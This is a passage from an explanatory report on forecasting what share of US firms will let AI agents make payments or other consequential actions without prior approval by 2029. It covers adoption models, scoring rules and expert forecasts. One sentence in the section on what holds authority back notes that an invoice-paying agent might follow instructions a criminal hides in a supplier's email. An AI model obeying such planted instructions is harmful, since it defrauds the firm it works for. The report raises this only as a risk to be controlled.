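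Dividing 14 by 32 gives 0.44, but this is an upper limit on the conversion rate, because some of the cuts may have happened at firms that hadn't expected any. If 5 percent of the firms that expected no cuts made them anyway, they account for 3.4 of the 14 percentage points, and only a third of the firms that expected cuts made them.

Firms have predicted their use of AI much better. Highfill and Samuels, in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, compared what businesses told the Census Bureau about their plans with what they reported six months later. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' summary, *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, the predictions came within two percentage points of actual use on average, though accuracy varied greatly between industries.

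Firms can predict the level of AI use closely and still be far off on its growth, because most firms that expect to use AI in six months already use it. Lichtenberg reports that use in late 2026 was 2.3 points above what firms had predicted six months earlier. Actual use was about 25 percent, so they must have predicted about 22.7 percent. If about 20 percent were using AI when they made the prediction, use grew by 5 points, nearly twice the 2.7 points they expected.

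When AI was newer, businesses instead overestimated how quickly they would adopt it. In the third quarter of 2023, they expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25 percent in six months, but it grew by 14 percent, according to TechInformed. Roughly half of the expected growth occurred, close to the ratio of 0.44 from McKinsey's job figures. Agents that act without approval are probably at a similarly early stage, so for now it is reasonable to assume that firms will carry out about half of their plans to give agents authority. As with consumers, this ratio will probably change as firms gain experience, and it could rise above one.

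In Gartner's 2025 survey, 17 percent of organizations had deployed AI agents, and planned deployments would raise that to 60 percent by mid-2027. If only 0.44 of the planned rise happens, the share will be 36 percent. For deployment alone, 60 percent may be the closer estimate, because adding an agent to existing software is easier than cutting jobs. The 0.44 ratio seems safer for estimating how many firms will let agents pay suppliers, because that requires new controls and changes to people's work.

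### What holds authority back or releases it

Criminal attacks can cause large losses on top of those from ordinary errors. An agent that reads suppliers' emails might follow instructions a criminal has hidden in one. In the earlier example, a 1 percent yearly chance of a $2 million fraud adds $20,000 to the expected cost and raises the break-even point from 40,000 invoices to about 53,000. A daily limit that caps the loss at $200,000 would lower the break-even point to about 41,000. Security controls like this could increase delegation more than a modest improvement in the agent's accuracy would.

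Audit requirements can rule out delegation however large the saving. Managers of companies listed in the United States must assess their controls over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies an auditor must also examine them. A clerk's approval of payments is often one of these controls. A firm that removes it has to show that something else does the same job, such as automatically matching each invoice to an order and a delivery. The ceiling on delegation could therefore rise suddenly once a few large audit firms accept a particular substitute.

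A firm's expected loss depends on who is liable for the agent's mistakes. If the agent's vendor agreed to cover mistaken payments, the firm in the example would save the full $2 per invoice. Vendors may be reluctant to agree as long as one flaw could produce claims from thousands of customers at once.

Operating costs also limit delegation, though they may be a sign of heavy use too. About one in five of McKinsey's respondents said these costs constrained their organization's use of AI, with the highest shares in technology (25 percent) and at financial institutions (24 percent). The organizations that gain most from AI reported limits on coding agents three times as often as others. Kharazian found that the average price Ramp's customers paid per million tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, fell 21 percent in a month. But McKinsey's Michael Chui notes that firms' token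 use has grown faster than the price has fallen.

Firms may also have to change the work around the agent, as AT&T did with its switchboards. Nearly three quarters of the organizations that gain most from AI had fundamentally redesigned some of their work for it, compared with a quarter of the others. They were also more likely to have decided when a person must check an AI's output, so using agents widely doesn't require removing every check. However, the successful group had only 92 respondents, and better-run organizations may both redesign their work and earn more from AI without one causing the other.

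Competition can raise or lower a firm's gain from adopting a technology, and Battisti, Canepa and Stoneman's model allows for both. Late adopters may gain less if rivals have already used the technology to cut prices, but they gain more if suppliers have changed their invoices to suit agents. Firms can't easily see who approves a rival's payments, so they probably don't imitate each other much in delegating that work. Imitation should be stronger in customer service, where customers notice when a competitor gives refunds within seconds.

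### Software development compared with lending

Agents have spread furthest in software. In McKinsey's survey, 31 percent of respondents from technology companies were scaling agents in software engineering. At financial institutions and insurers, the share was no higher than 17 percent in any function, although the survey included only 44 people from insurers. Kharazian finds that engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the AI spending Ramp could assign to a department in October.

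Finance firms use AI readily. In Ramp's spring figures, 68 percent of its finance customers were paying for AI, second only to technology companies at 77 percent. Finance differs from other industries in what firms let agents do.

A developer can run thousands of automatic tests on an agent's code within minutes and restore the previous version if something breaks. A bank that lets an agent approve loans may wait a year or more to learn which borrowers default. Suppose 2 percent of borrowers default when staff make the decisions and 3 percent when the agent does. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual statistical standard, the bank would need about 3,800 loans approved by staff and another 3,800 approved by the agent. By the time it knew how many had defaulted, the vendor would probably have replaced the agent with a new version.

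Lending mistakes also harm people outside the firm, since a creditworthy applicant who is refused may lose a house. American lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal, but the law doesn't forbid automation, and lenders have used scoring programs to approve routine loans for decades. A bank can test a fixed scoring formula once and keep using it, but an agent may reason differently about two similar applicants. Banks will therefore probably let agents collect documents and pass them to an existing scoring program well before they let agents decide who gets a loan.

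Even in software, employees still seem to start and supervise most of the work. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) points out that agents working around the clock would use as many tokens on Sundays as on other days. Among Ramp's customers, Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8 percent in late 2025 to 6.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, close to its 6.5 percent share of card transactions.

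The Sunday figures are weaker evidence than they look. If round-the-clock agents used tokens evenly through the week and all other use followed the weekly pattern of card transactions, these agents would have accounted for about 42 percent of tokens in late 2025 and none by the following autumn. Such a collapse is hard to believe when coding agents were improving so quickly. More likely, many early users were programmers who worked at weekends, and ordinary office use has since grown. Even an unsupervised agent that pays invoices or answers customers would also be busiest on weekdays, when the invoices and questions arrive.

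Customer service could be the next function to give agents more authority. Its share of the spending that Ramp could classify rose from 0.8 percent in June to 13.3 percent in October. But the increase covers only four months, and the spending includes chatbots that answer questions as well as agents that issue refunds.

A forecaster should ask about particular decisions within a regulated function, such as approving or refusing an insurance claim. Suppose a person's check costs $15 per claim, and without it an agent wrongly pays an extra 5 percent of claims, which average $200. Dropping the check saves the insurer $15 per claim and loses it $10, so it can let the agent pay small claims without review. But a wrongly refused claim costs the customer money and may bring a complaint or a lawsuit. Insurers therefore have good reason to let agents approve small claims years before they let agents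 refuse any.

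## Combining the estimates into a forecast and scoring it

Suppose a forecaster wants to know what share of US firms will let an agent in at least one business function take consequential actions, such as making payments or deleting data, without prior approval in December 2029. A firm of any size counts if an agent takes at least ten such actions that month, even if people check them afterwards.

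The Census Bureau's AI supplement, described in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, already covers business functions and workers' tasks. If the bureau added an item about approval, the forecaster could use the supplement to settle the question. If no representative survey has included such an item by the end of 2030, the forecaster cancels the question.

Testing the wording on a few people first is worthwhile. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts from 339 experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys about once a month. It leaves out a question about AI in classrooms because, despite extensive vetting, forecasters had interpreted it in opposing ways.

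### Four cases

This example assumes that 5 percent of firms delegate in this way in December 2026. No survey has measured the share. In the Census supplement, at most about 6 percent of firms could have handed any task over completely last winter, so the share could be 5 percent, but it could also be 2 percent. The starting share, the weights and the parameters below are all assumptions, chosen only to show the method.

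To project from a known starting share, the forecaster divides it by the ceiling to get F₀, the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, and calculates:

x₀ = (1 − F₀) / (p + qF₀)

F(t) = (1 − p·x₀·e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + q·x₀·e^(−(p+q)t))

F(t) is the share of eventual adopters who will have adopted after t more years, and multiplying it by the ceiling gives the share of all firms. If 5 percent of firms have adopted now and the ceiling is 60 percent, F₀ is 5/60, or 0.083. If p is 0.03 and q is 0.38, x₀ is 14.9 and F(3) is 0.328, so about 20 percent of all firms will have adopted after three years.

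All three growth cases use p = 0.03.

| Case | Ceiling | q | Weight | Share in December 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | 5% | – | 0.20 | 5% |
| Limited | 30% | 0.38 | 0.25 | 14% |
| Broad | 60% | 0.38 | 0.35 | 20% |
| Fast | 90% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 47% |

The mean, which is the sum of each share multiplied by its weight, is about 21 percent. The median is about 20 percent, because the cumulative weight passes 0.50 in the broad case.

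The recent spread of AI in general gives a rough check on these speeds. Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, reports that the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from 4.6 percent at the start of 2024 to 10 percent in September 2025. Over 20 months, the limited case rises from 5 percent to just under 10 percent, the broad case to 12 percent and the fast case to 23 percent. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts growth in the 12 months to September 2025 at 68 percent. At that rate, a 5 percent share would reach 24 percent in three years.

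This supports putting most of the weight on the two middle cases. It doesn't rule out the fast case, because a vendor can change a default setting for thousands of firms at once.

### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time. When one weight changes, the others rise or fall in proportion.

| Change | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 21% |
| Starting share of 2% | 14% | 15% |
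| Starting share of 10% | 28% | 28% |
| Weight of 0.40 on the stall | 14% | 17% |
| Weight of 0.10 on the fast case | 14% | 18% |
| Weight of 0.40 on the fast case | 20% | 27% |
| p of 0.003 in every growth case | 14% | 16% |
| Ceiling of 90% in the broad case | 25% | 23% |

The starting share affects the forecast most. Raising it from 2 to 10 percent almost doubles the mean, so a good survey of what firms allow today would improve the forecast more than a better curve would. Over three years, speed matters more than the ceiling. Raising the ceiling in the broad case from 60 to 90 percent adds five points to its result, and raising q to 0.80 as well adds another 23.

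The choice of survey could matter even more. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI* and found that 69 percent of firms used AI. Allen's figure for US firms at the end of 2025, from the Census Bureau's survey, is about 18 percent. The samples cover different countries, but the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* attributes this kind of gap mostly to measurement, because surveys ask very different questions. The starting share and the final result therefore have to come from the same survey with the same wording.

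### From four cases to a full distribution

Taken literally, the four cases assign zero probability to a share of 30 percent. The median also moves from 20 to 14 percent after a small change in the weights, because it can take only four values. The forecaster can fix both problems by giving each case a range instead of a single value.

One way to set a range around each case is to work with odds, which keeps every share between 0 and 100 percent. A share of 20 percent means one adopter for every four non-adopters, or odds of 0.25. Suppose that if a case is correct, the true odds have a 50 percent chance of falling between half and double the predicted odds. The range is then about 11 to 33 percent for the broad case, 31 to 64 percent for the fast case, and 3 to 10 percent for the stall, which allows for firms withdrawing permission.

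If the log of the odds follows a bell curve in each case, combining the four cases with their weights gives:

| Chance that the share is lower | 5% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of firms | 2% | 8% | 17% | 35% | 67% |

The chance that at least 10 percent of firms delegate is 68 percent. The chance that at least 25 percent do is 37 percent, and the chance that at least half do is 13 percent.

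Past errors can guide how much to widen each case. In Wagenvoort's tests, forecasts at a similar stage typically missed by a factor of about 2 to 2.5. The middle half of the combined distribution, from 8 to 35 percent, fits that record because it extends a little more than a factor of two on either side of the median. If each case's range ran only from two thirds to one and a half times the predicted odds, the middle half would shrink to between 9 and 30 percent, which is probably too narrow. Widening every case by the full factor of 2.5 would count some uncertainty twice, because the differences between the cases already include part of it.

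Several people can set the weights together using the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates, see the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a review of 13 Delphi studies about the future of AI. If each expert instead produces a full distribution, Murphy and colleagues warn that averaging the distributions can produce a poorly calibrated forecast even when each one is well calibrated.

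### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score, which the Forecasting Research Institute uses for yes-or-no questions, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. The forecast gives a 37 percent chance that at least a quarter of firms will delegate, so it scores (1 − 0.37)², or about 0.40, if they do and 0.37², or about 0.14, if they don't. Someone who answers 50 percent to every question always scores 0.25.

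Forecasters don't improve their expected score by exaggerating. For someone who believes the probability is 37 percent, the expected score is 0.23 for reporting 37 percent and a worse 0.31 for reporting 10 percent. However, Murphy and colleagues note that large prizes for the top performers can encourage people to report more extreme forecasts than they believe.

A quantile score suits forecasts of a share. For a stated quantile f, with probability τ of a lower result, and an actual share y, the penalty is:

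τ(y − f) if y is at least f

(1 − τ)(f − y) if y is below f

At the 25 percent quantile (τ = 0.25), the penalty per point is three times as large for a forecast that is too high as for one that is too low. At the 75 percent quantile, the reverse is true.

The table adds up the penalties at the 25, 50 and 75 percent quantiles for two forecasts. One uses the quantiles above, and the other comes from a more confident forecaster.

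| Actual share | Forecast of 8, 17 and 35% | Forecast of 18, 20 and 22% |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 9.25 | 11 |
| 20% | 8.25 | 1 |
| 40% | 23.25 | 29 |

The confident forecaster wins easily if the share turns out to be 20 percent, and loses in the other two cases. A single result can't show whether that forecaster was skilful or lucky. It helps to ask the same question separately about payments, customer refunds and software changes, and to score forecasts for December 2027 and 2028 too. These results won't be fully independent, since one scandal or new default setting could affect them all.

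### Revising the forecast

After one year, the four cases predict shares of 5, 7.6, 8.9 and 13.8 percent. When a survey reports the actual share in December 2027, the forecaster can update the weights with Bayes' rule. The next table assumes that survey readings are normally distributed around each case's prediction, with a standard deviation of three percentage points.

| Reading in December 2027 | Stall | Limited | Broad | Fast | Mean forecast for 2029 |
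|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 20% | 25% | 35% | 20% | 21% |
| 5% | 38% | 33% | 29% | Under 1% | 12% |
| 9% | 12% | 32% | 49% | 8% | 18% |
| 14% | 1% | 8% | 27% | 64% | 37% |

A reading of 9 percent lowers the mean forecast, even though the share has almost doubled in a year, because it makes the fast case much less likely. The reading hardly helps distinguish a ceiling of 30 percent from one of 60 percent, because the forecasts under the two ceilings are still close together.

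Evidence about why firms delegate can improve on this:

| New observation | Revision |
|---|---|
| Large audit firms accept automatic checks in place of a person's approval | Raise the ceiling |
| Firms that were already free to delegate start sooner after prices or error rates fall | Raise q |
| A year after a fraud, firms that withdrew permission haven't restored it | Put more weight on the stall |
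| A vendor lets its agents act first by default | Raise the current share after checking that firms keep the setting, but leave q alone |
| A new model sets a benchmark record | Wait to see whether firms grant more authority |
| The survey changes its wording | Run both versions together once and adjust the series |

Estimates from small samples are noisy, so it helps to wait for more data before interpreting a change. If 9 percent of firms delegate, the standard error is about one percentage point for a random sample of 1,000 firms, but four points for a sample of 50 firms from one industry. Poleg, who charts AI time savings by industry, averages the data over three quarters because single quarters "bounce for sampling reasons alone".

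### What expert panels expect

Expert forecasts of AI adoption mostly predict how much people will use AI rather than how much authority they will give it, so they can't replace the weights above. But they do help us judge how wrong informed people's forecasts are, and in which direction.

The closest measure on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is the share of US work hours in which people use generative AI. In 2025 the median expert predicted 18 percent by 2030, and the median member of the public predicted 10 percent. The middle half of the experts' combined distribution runs from 7.3 to 34.6 percent. That is nearly the same range as in the agent forecast, though the measure is different and the experts were forecasting about two years further ahead. The standard deviation of the combined forecasts grew from 5.7 percentage points for 2025 to 13 for 2027 and 22 for 2030, so using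 the same range for every year is probably wrong for most of them.

The median forecast for 2025 was 4 percent, and Todd puts the outcome at 5.7 percent. The experts' forecasts were too low mainly because the survey gave them a baseline of 2 percent, which researchers later revised to 4.1 percent. The experts also overestimated growth, since their median was double the baseline they saw, while actual use grew by only about 40 percent from the revised figure.

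FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share had reached 6.3 percent by the second quarter of 2026. If it keeps growing by the same number of percentage points each year, it will be about 12 percent at the end of 2030. If it instead grows by the same percentage each year, it will be about 19 percent, close to the experts' forecast.

Bettors on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, expect somewhat more than the experts. The probabilities in *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?* imply a median of just under 10 percent, compared with the experts' 8 percent. That market also gives a 14 percent chance that the share will be below 5 percent, which would require a fall from the latest reading. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* implies a median of about 24 percent and gives a 20 percent chance that the share will exceed half. Few people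 have traded in either market.

The panel's forecast for driverless taxis looks much too high. The panel expected driverless cars to provide about 7 percent of US ride-hailing trips in 2027 and 20 percent in 2030. Waymo provides half a million rides a week, or about 71,000 a day, which is about 0.5 percent of the 13.6 million daily trips that Murphy and colleagues used as the total. To reach 7 percent alone, Waymo would need about 13 times as many rides. That is nearly four doublings, and its last doubling took 19 months. Other companies will contribute some trips, but probably not enough.

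The experts have instead underestimated progress in AI capabilities. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 the median expert expected the longest task AI could complete 80 percent of the time to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75 percent on the FrontierMath benchmark by 2030, but models had reached 94 percent by September 2026.

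An earlier tournament had a similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers forecasts that 169 domain experts and superforecasters made in 2022. On the questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both had underestimated AI progress. Raising every adoption estimate in response would make the driverless taxi forecast even less accurate.

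Firms' own plans have been more accurate over short periods. At the start of 2025, about 9 percent of firms planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve found that adoption by the end of June was in line with this. Over 20 percent then expected to use it in the first half of 2026, but the U.S. Census Bureau measured only 17 to 20 percent up to early May. By late 2026, use was 2.3 points above what firms had predicted. These errors were small and went in both directions, but six-month forecasts don't test whether anyone can forecast three years ahead.

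Surveys of experts are also subject to framing effects, selection bias and anchoring, the pull of the first number people see. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that asking the same people repeatedly may help separate real changes of mind from noise. The panel has begun to do this. Nine months after first estimating AI's impact by 2040, 264 experts and superforecasters estimated it again, and 74 percent stayed within one point on a scale of technological importance. The experts' average rose by 0.2 points and the superforecasters' by 0.4.

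### Common mistakes and their signs

Most mistakes leave a pattern in a forecaster's successive forecasts.

| Mistake | Sign |
|---|---|
| Estimating the ceiling from early data | The ceiling rises with every refit |
| Leaving out failure | The takeoff date moves back each year, but its probability never falls |
| Mixing definitions of adoption | The current share jumps whenever the source changes |
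| Using a poor starting figure | Growth is close to the forecast, but every level is off by a similar factor |
| Making ranges too narrow | Far more than half of results fall outside the middle half |
| Treating a benchmark record as adoption | The forecast rises after each new model, but surveys of authority don't |
| Overreacting to single readings | The forecast repeatedly rises and then falls back |

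Repeated revisions in the same direction are a warning that a forecaster may be updating too slowly. If forecasters have raised an estimate four times in a row and expect to raise it again next quarter, they already think the current estimate is too low, so it makes sense to make the expected change now.

Overwriting the old numbers would hide these patterns, so the forecaster should save each version with its date, weights, survey wording and the reason for the change. The forecaster should score the original forecast from December 2026 as well as the final revision, because a forecast that becomes accurate only in November 2029 is of little use to a firm that had to decide in 2027.
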